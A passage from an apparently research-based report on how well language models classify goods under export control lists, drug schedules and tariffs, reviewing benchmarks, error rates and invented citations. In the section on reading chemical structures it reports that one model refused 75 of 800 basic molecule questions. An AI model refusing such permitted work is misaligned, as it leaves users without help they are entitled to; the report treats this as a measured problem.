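The wording of the questions also helped sometimes. In one answer, the model wrote that the parameters in the description matched the thresholds in a particular ECCN. Someone who writes a question while looking at an entry will tend to include exactly the facts needed to apply it. For example, a chip description that gives only TPP and performance density points strongly to 3A090, since few other entries use those terms. A real datasheet might give neither figure and list dozens of irrelevant ones.

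IAPS considers asking a single commercial model one-off questions insufficient for a rigorous evaluation. If a model answered five out of five questions correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence, since $0.55^5 \approx 0.05$. To show with the same confidence that its error rate is below 1%, it would need about 300 correct answers in a row. IAPS sets an even higher standard, that the model should be at least as reliable as a licensing officer, because it believes that reviewing an answer takes as much work as producing one. It recommends that BIS run a pilot programme to measure accuracy and find the most common errors.

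### The Pacific Northwest tool

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a United States government laboratory, has a tool for this task called Assisted Export Control Compliance (AECC). It uses several agents to help a specialist decide whether an item meets the technical specifications of any ECCN. PNNL lists four components: "document schematization", candidate generation by retrieval, "declarative logic" and "semantic classification". The tool outputs a set of possible ECCNs, and a person makes the decision.

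The laboratory gives little further detail, but the terms suggest how the work is divided. Schematization presumably turns a datasheet into a fixed set of fields, much as the first stage of Zhang and colleagues' tariff system does with a shop listing. Retrieval then finds entries that might apply. Declarative logic means conditions written for a program to evaluate, such as "TPP of at least 4,800". The language model would then judge whether a description fits in meaning.

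This would suit the Commerce Control List well, because a program given the right numbers will apply a threshold correctly every time. It would not help if the first step had put the speed with sparsity in the speed field.

The laboratory's description includes no test results, and there appears to be no published evaluation of the tool. An evaluation would need to report both how often the correct ECCN appears among the candidates and how many candidates the specialist has to read, since a list of every ECCN would always contain the correct one. The cases where the tool finds no candidate matter most, because the specialist may take an empty list as a sign that the item is EAR99.

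### A test on British research projects

Alotaibi and colleagues, at the University of Liverpool, tested ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 on descriptions of 50 publicly funded research projects. A compliance officer had labelled each project by whether it should be subject to export control. The models had to answer the same yes-or-no question, without choosing a control code.

Across five versions of a simple question, ChatGPT-4o averaged 73.5% accuracy and LLaMA-3.3 averaged 70.2%. Supplying the official British control list made little difference, with ChatGPT-4o falling to 73.0% and LLaMA-3.3 rising to 71.6%. In the shop-listing tests, by contrast, removing the tariff text considerably lowered the best agent's score. The control list may have helped less because project summaries rarely contain the technical parameters it specifies.

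A sequence of yes-or-no questions written with an expert worked much better. It asked whether anything would leave the country, whether anyone might put it to military use, whether the item was on a control list and whether an exemption applied. The published percentages fit a set of 43 projects, of which 16 were controlled, so they convert to these counts:

| | Accuracy | Controlled projects found | False alarms |
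|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "not controlled" | 63% | 0 of 16 | 0 of 27 |
| ChatGPT-4o with the expert's questions | 86% | 14 of 16 | 4 of 27 |
| LLaMA-3.3 with the expert's questions | 84% | 15 of 16 | 6 of 27 |

The missing seven projects are probably the ones the officer had marked as ambiguous. The percentages for the earlier runs fit 15 controlled projects, not 16, so one label may have changed. The scores are probably also too favourable, because the expert refined the questions after reviewing the models' answers for the same projects.

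Alotaibi and colleagues also changed the partners in one project that both models had judged not controlled. When they added King Saud University in Saudi Arabia, both models changed their answer to controlled. When they added the University of Amsterdam instead, neither did. The researchers treat this as bias because the technical content was identical. But the models had to decide whether export controls applied to the project, and a foreign partner can legitimately affect that. The change would clearly be an error if the task were to choose the control code that fits the technology. One altered project is not enough to show whether the changed answers reflect prejudice or a crude application of the right legal test.

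### Why overall accuracy misleads

Most items under the export regulations are EAR99, according to the International Trade Administration's *Export Control Classification # (ECCN) and (EAR99)*, so overall accuracy is a poor measure. Suppose 200 of an exporter's 10,000 items are on the Commerce Control List. A program that always answers EAR99 would score 98% but miss all 200 controlled items.

Suppose another program performs as ChatGPT-4o did with the expert's questions, correctly flagging 14 of every 16 controlled items and wrongly flagging 4 of every 27 others. This is only an illustration, because the task is different.

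| | Always EAR99 | Rates from the British test |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled items found | 0 | 175 |
| Controlled items missed | 200 | 25 |
| False alarms | 0 | 1,452 |
| Overall accuracy | 98.0% | 85.2% |

The second program has much lower accuracy and is much more useful. It still lets 25 controlled items through, though, and only about one in nine of its warnings is correct. In the British test, 14 of its 18 warnings were correct, because controlled projects made up more than a third of the sample. If $\pi$ is the share of items that are controlled, $r$ the share of those that the program finds (its recall) and $f$ its false-alarm rate on the rest, the share of warnings that are correct (its precision) is

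$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

A proper test should therefore report recall and false alarms separately, and recalculate precision for the mix of items that an exporter or agency handles. For controlled items, it should also report how often the system found the right ECCN and the right paragraph within it, since flagging a chip as controlled under the wrong entry can still lead to the wrong licence decision. It should separately count items assigned to the wrong agency's list.

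The test also needs many controlled items. If 2% of items were controlled, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20, and a system that found all 20 could still miss up to 14% of controlled items overall. Showing a miss rate below 1% would take about 300 controlled items without a miss, which would require a random sample of about 15,000. It is more practical to include extra controlled items deliberately and adjust for their real share afterwards.

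The EAR99 items need to be difficult too. A test that only required distinguishing lithography machines from office chairs would give excellent recall and few false alarms but measure little. Chips just below a threshold and parts that a release provision excludes from control would be more informative. IAPS likewise recommends a wide range of items and as many unusual cases as possible, since officials already know how to classify the items they see often.

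Test inputs should resemble what officials and compliance staff receive. When people ask BIS whether an item needs a licence, it asks them for brochures, technical specifications or papers detailed enough to verify the item's classification. Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory in California, tells its staff to ask the vendor for the ECCN first. If the vendor does not know, a scientist or engineer who understands the technology works through the regulations with the compliance office. A test that gives a model only a two-line description leaves out both the technical documents and the expert help.

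A publicly available task from the legal AI company Harvey, *Compare Product Specifications Against Commerce Control List for Export Classification Memorandum*, comes closer. It supplies datasheets, a purchase order, preliminary classifications, end-use certificates and a screening report for an aerospace order. The model must write a classification memorandum, which passes only if it meets all 40 criteria. A model with an independent 98% chance of meeting each criterion would pass about 45% of the time, so the pass rate would be a poor measure of how often it chose the right ECCN. The task also includes excerpts from the Commerce Control List, which greatly reduces how much the model must search for the right entry.

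Some test items should lack a necessary fact. If the brochure for the example chip gave no die area, a model could not tell from the speed alone whether the chip belonged in 3A090.a or 3A090.b, and the correct response would be to ask the manufacturer.

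## Drug schedules: indirect evidence

No published test appears to measure how often language models put a substance in the right drug schedule. The nearest evidence comes from studies of how well they sort medicines by therapeutic use, answer pharmacy exam questions and read chemical structures. The relevance of these studies depends on what a scheduling decision involves.

### Named drugs and their chemical relatives

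Drugs named in a schedule are the easiest to classify. The DEA gives diazepam (Valium) as an example of a Schedule IV substance, and a model could classify it correctly from memory or a simple lookup.

Many entries also cover chemical relatives of the drugs they name, but not always the same relatives. According to the U.S. Code's *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2024), the Schedule I paragraph on opiates covers the isomers, esters, ethers and salts of the listed drugs. The next paragraph, on opium derivatives, covers isomers and salts but does not mention esters or ethers. (Isomers contain the same atoms in a different arrangement. The other three are compounds that chemists can make from the drug.)

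The definitions printed after the U.S. Code's *Congressional findings and declarations* normally limit "isomer" to optical isomers, such as mirror-image forms of a molecule. For the hallucinogens in Schedule I, the term also includes geometric isomers and positional isomers, which have the same groups attached in different places. A model that used the ordinary chemical meaning throughout would treat too many compounds as controlled.

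Chemically related drugs can also be in different schedules. Codeine is in Schedule II, but codeine-N-oxide and codeine methylbromide are in Schedule I. Like a residual category in the tariff, Schedule III covers derivatives of barbituric acid as a class, unless another schedule lists them. Phenobarbital and pentobarbital are both derivatives of barbituric acid, but Schedule IV lists phenobarbital, and the DEA puts pentobarbital in Schedule II.

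A model that retrieves the official text can still give the wrong answer. The 2024 edition of the U.S. Code still lists amphetamine, methylphenidate (Ritalin) and glutethimide in Schedule III, while the DEA lists all three in Schedule II. The Code reproduces the lists in the statute, and the updated schedules are in separate regulations. A model that relied on the Code alone could give the wrong schedule for Ritalin and support it with an accurate quotation from federal law.

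### Products that contain a controlled drug

The codeine limits given in the first section are only part of the test for a codeine product. The other active ingredients matter too, as these examples show:

| Product | Codeine | Other active ingredient | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet | 30 mg | None | II |
| Tablet | 30 mg | Paracetamol, in a therapeutic amount | III |
| Cough syrup | 15 mg per 5 ml (300 mg per 100 ml) | An expectorant, in a therapeutic amount | III |
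| Cough syrup | 10 mg per 5 ml (200 mg per 100 ml) | An expectorant, in a therapeutic amount | V |

A pharmacy record that says only "codeine 30 mg tablet" may not be enough to choose between the first two rows.

A drug's composition doesn't always determine its schedule either. GHB is in Schedule I, but its sodium salt, sodium oxybate, is in Schedule III when someone uses it under an approved or investigational drug application, according to LIMSWiki's *Controlled Substances Act*. The DEA lists "sodium oxybate" as another name for GHB, so a program that replaced synonyms with one standard name would erase this legal distinction.

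### Generic definitions and analogues

A generic definition controls a family of chemicals by structure. The federal definition of "cannabimimetic agents", for example, describes five structural classes and names 15 compounds. But to be covered, a compound that fits one of the classes must also activate a particular receptor in the body, "as demonstrated by binding studies and functional assays". A model that interpreted the structure perfectly would still need laboratory results to classify a compound the definition doesn't name.

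Analogues are even harder to classify. The U.S. Code defines them in three parts: a chemical structure substantially similar to that of a Schedule I or II substance, a substantially similar or greater effect on the central nervous system, and a person who represents or intends the substance to have such an effect. The word "or" comes before the third part, so on a literal reading, a similar structure alone would be enough. In *United States v. Demott* (2018), a federal appeals court called the wording "arguably unclear" and assumed, as both sides had, that the law requires both a similar structure and a similar effect.

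An analogue counts as a Schedule I substance only to the extent that someone intends it for human consumption. The U.S. Code's *Treatment of controlled substance analogues* lists factors for judging this, including how the seller markets the substance and how its price compares with the normal price of the product it is sold as. Two identical powders can therefore differ in legal status. A test question that asks a model whether a substance is an analogue, given only the molecule, has no complete answer.

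Like the DEA, Health Canada (2023) will say on request whether it considers a substance controlled when the schedules don't name it. Canada's schedules name over 300 substances, but terms such as "derivative" and "analogue" extend them to many more. The agencies' replies could serve as an answer key for testing models, as customs rulings do for tariff codes, but neither agency mentions a public collection of them in describing its service.

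### Tests on prescriptions and pharmacy examinations

Pharmacists must pass the Multistate Pharmacy Jurisprudence Examination for a licence in participating American jurisdictions. According to *A Novel Approach to Pharmacy Practice Law Instruction*, it covers state and federal pharmacy law, including the rules on controlled substances. There appears to be no published test of language models on it. An overall score would be weak evidence of how reliably they assign drugs to schedules, because the examination also covers record-keeping, staffing, licensing and other subjects.

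China's pharmacist examination also includes a law paper. In *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, Huang, Sun and Liu (2026) tested five models on the examination in April 2026, using 120 questions from each of four papers. All five models passed overall, with scores from 72.5% for ChatGPT 5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi 2.6. Their average score was lowest on the law paper, at 76.5%, even though guessing was easier there, with four options per question instead of five. The best score on that paper was 81.7%.

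Controlled drugs are only one topic in the law paper, and Huang and colleagues do not report a separate score for them. They suggest that part of the problem is that the law changes often, and training data may not include the changes. The models could output only the letters of their answers, so the results don't show whether they could find and apply a current legal text.

Huang and colleagues also conclude that models are relatively weak on complex chemical structures, but their figures hardly support this. Models averaged 84.3% on the test paper that includes medicinal chemistry, the second-highest average of the four papers, and would have averaged 88.8% without ChatGPT's 66.7%. That paper also covers pharmacology, drug preparation and analysis, so its score doesn't measure how well models read chemical structures.

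In *AI-Powered Drug Classification and Indication Mapping for Pharmacoepidemiologic Studies* (2025), Ogorek, Rhoads and colleagues tested a task closer to pharmacy work. In July 2024 they gave GPT-4o 200 prescription entries from an automatic pill dispenser, such as "apo-ramipril|1 pill of 10.0 MG, 1 pill of 5.0 MG". The model had to choose a group for each entry in the ATC system, which classifies drugs internationally by the part of the body they act on and their use. The researchers judged 175 answers perfect (87.5%), 10 slightly wrong and 15 seriously wrong (7.5%). The 95% confidence interval for the rate of serious errors is roughly 4% to 11%.

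Drugs in the same ATC group can differ in legal status. Morphine and high-dose aspirin are both in the analgesics group, but only morphine is a controlled substance. The study is more informative about the step before classification, which is identifying the product. GPT-4o mistook Statex, a Canadian brand of morphine, for a statin, presumably because the names look alike. In a scheduling system, that mistake would cause a Schedule II opioid to be treated as an uncontrolled heart medicine, even if every later step were correct. The researchers could not reproduce the error when they retried the entry in a different OpenAI interface.

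The study also shows that a model can identify a drug without taking the dose into account. With the first set of instructions, which asked only for codes, GPT-4o put aspirin first in the group for preventing blood clots at daily doses of both 81 mg and 3,000 mg. When Ogorek and colleagues told it to reason about the dose before answering, it moved higher doses to the painkillers. Applying the codeine rules also requires attention to quantity. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones would probably do better, but the study has no comparable figures for them.

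### Reading chemical structures

To apply a generic definition, a model has to recognise the parts of a molecule. Tests of this usually give the molecule in SMILES, a notation that represents a structure as a line of text (ethanol is CCO).

In the most recent test, *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) asked 13 models 800 questions about molecules written in SMILES, without access to chemistry software. The questions covered functional groups (small arrangements of atoms that give a molecule much of its chemical behaviour), the number of rings and six other properties. Claude Fable 5 had the best average, 96.4%, with Claude Opus 5 answering the questions that Fable 5 refused. On functional groups, ten of the 13 models scored between 93% and 98%.

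These scores are high, but a legal definition can be less forgiving than the test. The score for functional groups is the overlap between the model's list $M$ and the correct list $C$:

$$\frac{|M \cap C|}{|M \cup C|}.$$

A model that finds four of a molecule's five groups and adds no false ones gets 80%. If every flawed answer scored 80%, an average of 96% would mean that the model made an error on one molecule in five. Missing a single group can change whether a molecule appears to fit a definition.

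Some low scores may reflect differences in convention more than lack of skill. GPT-5.6 Sol counted hydrogen-bond donors correctly for only about 65% of the molecules, while GPT-5.5, an earlier model from the same company, did so for 98% to 100%. The newer model may have used a different counting rule. Legal definitions also have their own conventions, such as for the word "isomer", so a model needs to be given the definition as well as the structure.

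Refusals are another practical problem. At its highest effort setting, Claude Fable 5 refused 75 of these 800 basic questions, which lowers its average to 87.5% if refusals count as errors. Wang and colleagues also measured how often models refuse requests to help make controlled drugs, but a refusal does not show whether a model can identify the drug's schedule.

Wang and colleagues took their molecules from ChEMBL, a public database, so the models may have seen many of them in training. Generic definitions matter most for compounds that nobody has listed yet, which models are less likely to have seen. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MoleCode unlocks structural intelligence in large language models*, tested three older models and found that accuracy with SMILES fell from 42% on moderately familiar molecules to 20% on novel ones. Accuracy stayed between 76% and 80% when they gave the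 models a longer description that listed every atom and bond. *MolecularIQ* (2026) also found that models depend on familiar ways of writing a molecule, since writing the same molecule as a different SMILES string affected their answers.

The models in the August test may have largely overcome this weakness, but Wang and colleagues do not break their results down by how familiar the molecules are. Writing out the atoms and bonds is easy in any case, because ordinary software can convert SMILES into the longer form without error.

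### Software that matches structures to the law

Companies that handle large chemical collections can use rule-based software instead. Certara (2025), which sells such software, says its specialists turn each generic definition into a query that a computer can compare with a molecule. Most of these queries are Markush structures, which have a fixed core and a set of permitted groups for each variable part.

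One query can cover too many molecules to list. Certara takes part of the US definition of fentanyl-related substances and, even under a restricted reading, counts nine variable positions with 26 options each. That gives $26^9$, or about 5 trillion, combinations. A program can still check whether a given molecule is among them.

The matching is deterministic, so the same molecule and query always give the same result. But the query is a specialist's interpretation of the law, and if the specialist misreads a phrase, the program will repeat the error for every affected molecule. Certara acknowledges that Markush structures can't express some definitions, which need additional programming. *Chemical classification program synthesis using generative artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a similar limit in ClassyFire, a general system for sorting chemicals. Its developers had to combine more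 than 9,000 structural patterns with programmed logic to define 4,825 categories, and nobody has updated the system since 2016.

A structural match also can't settle legal criteria that don't concern structure. The American definition of fentanyl-related substances excludes any substance with an approval or exemption under federal drug law, so the software needs another source for that information. Nor can a structural match establish whether a substance meets the receptor tests for cannabimimetic agents or how an analogue is intended to be used.

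As a demonstration, Certara checked about 2.3 million ChEMBL molecules against the laws of 18 countries in roughly three hours. The program found 1,108 fentanyl derivatives under Singapore's rules, 214 under those of the United States and 25 under Germany's. Certara attributes the spread to the laws themselves, because countries that list individual derivatives had similar counts, while those with generic definitions differed widely. This explanation is plausible, but the company gives no error rate, so readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the laws and how much from how its specialists encoded them. In a better test, a second team would encode the same definitions independently and then examine every molecule on which the two versions disagreed.

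Language models can also judge directly whether a definition covers a molecule. *MarkushGrapher-2* (2026) mentions two systems, Uni-SMART and PatentFinder, that do this for the Markush structures in patents, but criticises them as impractical for large collections because the model must run once for every document. This is less of a problem for drug law, which has far fewer generic definitions than there are patents. However, accuracy on patents might not carry over to statutes, which have their own exceptions and defined terms.

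A safer system would have the language model call the matching software as a tool. Given a shipping list, the model would pick out the product names and look up each structure in a chemical database rather than supply it from memory. *ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested models on hazardous chemicals, and the best result for converting between names, formulas and other representations was 68.0%, although the models were older. The software would then compare the structures with the definitions in force on the shipping date. For a product such as cough syrup, the model would extract the ingredients and amounts from the label, and a second program could then apply the quantity limits.

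The tool would have to return more than "match" or "no match". For a cannabimimetic agent, it should report that the structure fits but that the receptor data are missing. If no definition matches, it should list the laws it checked and report that the substance could still be controlled as an analogue. Otherwise the language model might respond to an empty result by stating that the substance is legal.

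## What legal-reasoning benchmarks add

Direct evidence on export control numbers and drug schedules is thin, so general tests of legal reasoning might seem a useful substitute. Models do well on many of them. Law professors gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seven grades in the A range and one B+ on their final exams, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), the broadest collection of such tests, has 162 tasks that legal professionals either wrote or helped adapt from existing data. Vals AI, a company that tests models, keeps a running comparison of scores, also titled *LegalBench*, in which Claude Fable 5 had the best score in October 2026, at 88.56%.

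Five models have scores on both LegalBench and the ATLAS test of customs rulings, although the exact versions and settings may differ:

| Model | LegalBench | ATLAS, six digits | ATLAS, ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.3% | 31.0% | 13.5% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 77.2% | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.9% | 8.0% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.3% | 26.5% | 2.5% |

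The two rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of 0.7. But with only five models, chance would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in nine, and some of the ATLAS scores are doubtful.

A LegalBench score may help separate strong models from weak ones, but it gives little idea of how many products a model will classify correctly. GPT-5 is only ten points ahead of GPT-OSS-120B on LegalBench, yet it got 50 complete tariff codes right and GPT-OSS-120B got three. The score is even less useful for estimating how much 2026 models have improved at classification, because Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5 by only 2.5 points on LegalBench.

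### Separating the skills

Classifying the 3D-printing filament required finding the right heading and notes, reading the exclusions, recognising the thread as a monofilament, comparing its thickness with the threshold, and choosing one code. A model can misclassify the filament by failing at any one of these steps, even if it is good at the others.

Guha and colleagues similarly divide legal reasoning into spotting the issue, recalling the rule, applying it to the facts and reaching a conclusion. LegalBench has separate tasks for these skills, and others for interpreting legal text and analysing arguments. The overall score averages the results of all these tasks, so it doesn't show which skill a model lacks.

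*A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) introduced SARA, an earlier test that focuses on applying statutes. It contains nine simplified sections of the United States tax code and 376 short cases about them. In 276 cases, the question is whether a particular provision applies, and in the other 100 it is how much tax someone owes. SARA keeps many of the features that make tariffs difficult, including exceptions, cross-references and numerical limits. A program handwritten in Prolog, a language for logical rules, answered every question correctly, but the language models of the time did poorly.

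By 2023, GPT-3 could correctly answer 71 of 100 yes-or-no questions from SARA, a US tax-law benchmark, where guessing would get about 50 right. In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) found that the model sometimes relied on inaccurate recall of the real tax code. To rule out recall, they generated statutes using invented words.

In one of these, subsection (b) defines a "soultratessly" as any oxideney or any chastiles, and subsection (c) defines a "parkinse" as any portle or any frestes. The question is whether subsection (b) applies to Alexis, who is a portle. It doesn't, because portles appear only in subsection (c), but GPT-3 answered that it does. The question tests only whether a model can match a fact to a legal term, because the prompt includes the whole statute, which has no exceptions, arithmetic or vague words, and the model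 can't have seen the terms before.

GPT-3 answered 78% of the questions on statutes of this size correctly, and 100% after seeing two worked examples. With larger statutes, it reached only 81% even with examples. These scores are out of date, but the errors are still of interest. In 2,204 of the 2,272 errors, GPT-3 concluded that a provision applied when it did not. A tariff classifier with that tendency would rarely reach a residual category, because it would choose one of the more specific categories first. It is unknown whether current models have the same tendency with tariff headings.

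SARA is less useful for testing new models. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) notes that it has been online since 2020 and is part of LegalBench, so models may have seen the questions in training. Its statutes also avoid ambiguity. Blair-Stanek and colleagues contrast them with the customs statute in *Nix v. Hedden*, under which the United States Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were vegetables.

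### Matching property to bankruptcy exemptions

*OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026), the legal-reasoning benchmark that most resembles tariff classification, is about bankruptcy. A person who files for bankruptcy in the United States can protect some property from creditors if it belongs to an exempt category, such as a motor vehicle up to a certain value. In one task, a model receives a list of someone's property and the relevant statutes, and has to find every exemption that covers each item. One couple's list includes a calico cat, a pistol, a wall hanging and a savings account that is in a debtor's name but belongs to a nephew.

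Legal experts encoded the statutes and labelled over 500 items of property. Software then combined these into 9,765 problems and calculated the answers. The scores below are for finding the right exemptions, at three levels of difficulty:

| Model | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.4% | 74.4% | 55.4% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 90.1% | 74.3% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.0% | 74.0% | 54.9% |
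| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 52.2% | 27.6% | 22.4% |

These are F1 scores, which give partial credit. If $M$ is the model's set of exemptions for an item and $C$ is the correct set, the score for that item is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|M \cap C|}{|M| + |C|}.$$

A model that finds one of two correct exemptions and adds no wrong ones gets 67%. Exact-match accuracy would give it zero.

Much of the difficulty at the advanced level seems to come before any matching begins. The exemptions a debtor can claim depend on where the debtor lived before filing, under a rule that looks back 730 days. GPT-5 scored only 61.2% on working out which jurisdiction's exemptions applied. In a separate set of problems on this rule, every reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering) lost at least 14.5 points when the debtor had four past homes instead of three. An importer normally knows which country's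 tariff applies and needs only the edition in force on the right date, so this part of the test is harder than its customs equivalent.

In other ways the test is easier. Servantez and colleagues left out provisions with subjective standards, such as whether something is "reasonably necessary", and either removed references to outside laws or copied in the text of those laws. They also included every fact needed in each description. A tariff test built this way would have to leave out "essential character" and most of the shop listings in HSCodeComp. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably score higher.

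### Wrong rule, wrong facts or wrong arithmetic

Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DeonticBench*, looked more closely at where errors arise. Their 6,232 questions cover federal taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. Each question comes with the rules and facts. A model can either answer directly or translate them into a Prolog program, which ordinary software then runs.

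The tests of 2025 models used small sets of especially hard questions. On 35 of SARA's questions about tax owed, o3 had the best score, 44.4%, counting answers within one dollar as correct. On 80 baggage questions, o3 scored 18.5% when it wrote programs without seeing examples and 90.8% when it saw some. Because that gap is so large, a low score may reflect the required format more than the model's grasp of the rules.

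Another reason for the low housing scores is probably that the selection process favoured questions that models consistently get wrong. Some of the official answers may be wrong too. The questions need only a yes or no, so guessing should give an F1 score near 50%, averaged over the two answers. When they answered directly, all eight general-purpose models scored between 17% and 32%, and ignorance alone wouldn't put them so far below chance.

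For questions that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 all failed on every attempt, Dou and colleagues compared the models' programs with correct ones. These are the causes when the models had no examples:

| Area | Wrong rule | Wrong facts | Wrong calculation | Programming error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 35% | 52% | 13% | 0% |
| Baggage fees | 12% | 6% | 75% | 7% |
| Immigration appeals | 77.3% | 0% | 0% | 22.7% |
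| Housing law | 93.5% | 0% | 0% | 6.5% |

Tariff classification seems closest to the bottom two rows. In Zhang and colleagues' system, most heading errors happened when the model had the legal notes and the answer key's heading was among its candidates, but it ranked another heading first. A calculator would help with baggage fees and the performance formula for advanced chips, but not with those errors. The table can't show whether models failed to find the rule or misread its exceptions, because "wrong rule" covers both.

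### Partly right answers in tax work

Newer scores from tax tests show how much partial credit matters. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, July 2025) gave models all the information needed for 51 fairly simple tax returns. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 81.22% of the checked lines right but only 32.35% of the returns, because a single mistake often spread to later lines.

Columbia DAPLab's *TaxLab* tested much newer models on 55 invented taxpayers. Claude Fable 5.1 filled in 91.9% of the important fields correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest share of returns with all of those fields correct, at 64.0%. The models were given official guidance and an empty tax return, but had to ask a simulated taxpayer specific questions to get some of the facts. A tariff test could do the same with a simulated seller, and a model would then score better if it asked whether a phone film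 is self-adhesive.

Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, updated in September 2026, uses 193 research questions, mostly on corporate tax. Another language model grades each answer against a checklist written by tax experts, which averages about 24 items. Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 77.64% when partial credit counts, but it passed every check on only 49.22% of the questions.

The results by category also help to separate the skills. The best score was 87.97% for calculations, 81.29% for finding rules and sources, and 71.08% for disputes and procedure, which includes working out which rules and rulings apply. GPT-5.5, which did so well on the law exams, scored 44.23% on finding rules and passed every check on 21.76% of all the questions. (On wider legal research, the best model passed every check on 55.77% of tasks in Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*.)

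Partial credit is too generous a measure of whether a model can get a tariff code right, because customs won't accept a code that is mostly correct. But requiring an answer to pass every check is too strict, since a tax memo that reaches the right conclusion can fail for omitting a supporting detail.

### Prompts and error correction in export control

Only one of these studies, Alotaibi and colleagues' test on British research projects, concerns export control. They ran both models on all 50 projects with six wordings of the question, with and without the UK Strategic Export Control List, which produced 1,200 answers. Later stages brought the total to more than 1,400.

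Wording affected accuracy more than the list did. Without the list, the gap between the best and worst of five wordings was 7 percentage points for ChatGPT-4o and 11.6 for LLaMA-3.3. Supplying the list barely changed average accuracy, but with the original wording, it reduced LLaMA-3.3's share of "maybe" answers from 55% to 8%.

The researchers then told the models to reconsider their wrong answers and look for mistakes. ChatGPT-4o corrected 4 of its 11 errors and LLaMA-3.3 corrected none. Even ChatGPT-4o's result probably overstates how well this would work in practice, because the researchers already knew which answers were wrong. A compliance officer would have to ask the model to reconsider every answer, and it might then change some correct ones.

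The expert's yes-or-no questions, such as whether postgraduate students were overseas, helped most, perhaps because they were specific to the decision being made. The written decision rules in HSCodeComp, which had not clearly helped, only paraphrased general principles.

On the ambiguous projects, ChatGPT-4o's self-reported confidence averaged between 82% and 92%, depending on the wording and whether the model had the list. LLaMA-3.3's confidence was lower and varied more. These figures show only that ChatGPT-4o is more consistent, although Alotaibi and colleagues conclude that it is better calibrated under uncertainty. Confidence of nearly 90% is probably too high for a case that an expert finds ambiguous.

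### From yes or no to thousands of codes

Many legal-reasoning benchmarks offer only a few possible answers. Random guessing gets about half of SARA's yes-or-no questions right, but it would rarely pick the correct tariff subheading from 5,612 options.

Even a high score on yes-or-no questions can translate into a low one on classification. Suppose a model can tell whether a given heading covers a product 95% of the time, and it judges separately each of the forty or so headings that Zhang and colleagues' search produces. It would wrongly accept about two of the 39 incorrect headings on average. If its errors were independent, the chance of accepting the correct heading and rejecting all the others would be

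$$0.95^{40} \approx 13\%.$$

To reach 90%, a model would need to be right about 99.7% of the time on each heading. Real models do better than this calculation suggests, because most wrong headings are easy to reject and a model can compare the rest with one another. But the remaining headings are the ones it is most likely to get wrong.

Most of the tests also supply the relevant rules, so they don't show whether a model could have found those rules itself. On the other hand, preparing a tax return or a legal memo requires far more writing and calculation than choosing a tariff code, so a low score on those tasks doesn't mean a model is bad at classification.

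A more useful test would combine the invented words of Blair-Stanek and colleagues with the generated problems of *OpenExempt*. Researchers could write an imaginary tariff with hundreds of headings, exclusion notes and residual categories, and use software to determine the single correct code for each product. Models could not have memorised this tariff. Comparing their scores with and without the relevant notes supplied would show how many errors come from failing to find the rule and how many from misapplying it.

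## Invented codes and citations

A language model that suggests a tariff code usually cites support for it, such as a legal note or a customs ruling on a similar product. The code or the ruling may not exist. A real ruling or note may not support the code, or may no longer support it because the ruling or note has been revoked or amended.

### How each fault arises

A model writes a code the way it writes a sentence, choosing each piece because it is likely to follow the pieces before it, without checking the tariff. Zhang and colleagues point out that a made-up code looks like a valid one, since both are strings of digits. Looking the code up in the current tariff shows whether it exists. In the shop-listing tests, this check would have eliminated almost a third of GPT-5's unaided answers.

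Models invent rulings in the same way, and may be more prone to inventing them than notes, because the text of a law will have appeared in their training data far more often than any one decision about it. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), 66.9% of the models' references to court precedents were wrong, compared with 14.8% of their references to statutes.

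Looking up a ruling number is less conclusive than looking up a code. CBP's database holds more than 200,000 rulings, so an invented number may belong to a real ruling on another product. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) describe an American case citation labelled "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" whose volume and page number lead to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Anyone checking a citation therefore has to compare the name or product as well as the number.

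When a model cites a real source that doesn't support its claim, the error often comes from retrieval. The search program picks texts that resemble the question, and the model may then cite them as proof because of that resemblance alone. For *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues asked the legal research tool Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool named a real case by a different judge, probably because the plaintiff was called William Luther.

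Revoked and amended sources cause errors because their old text remains in training data and databases. A search for similar wording or a lookup can confirm that a ruling exists, but not that it is still in force. Lawyers check this with a citator, a service that records which decisions later courts have overturned.

| Fault | Does a simple lookup catch it? | What a reliable check needs |
|---|---|---|
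| Code does not exist | Yes | The tariff in force on the date of import |
| Ruling does not exist | Usually | A complete database, and a comparison of the products |
| Real source does not support the code | No | Someone to read the source with the product's facts at hand |
| Real source since revoked or amended | No | A record of later changes |

### Correctness and groundedness

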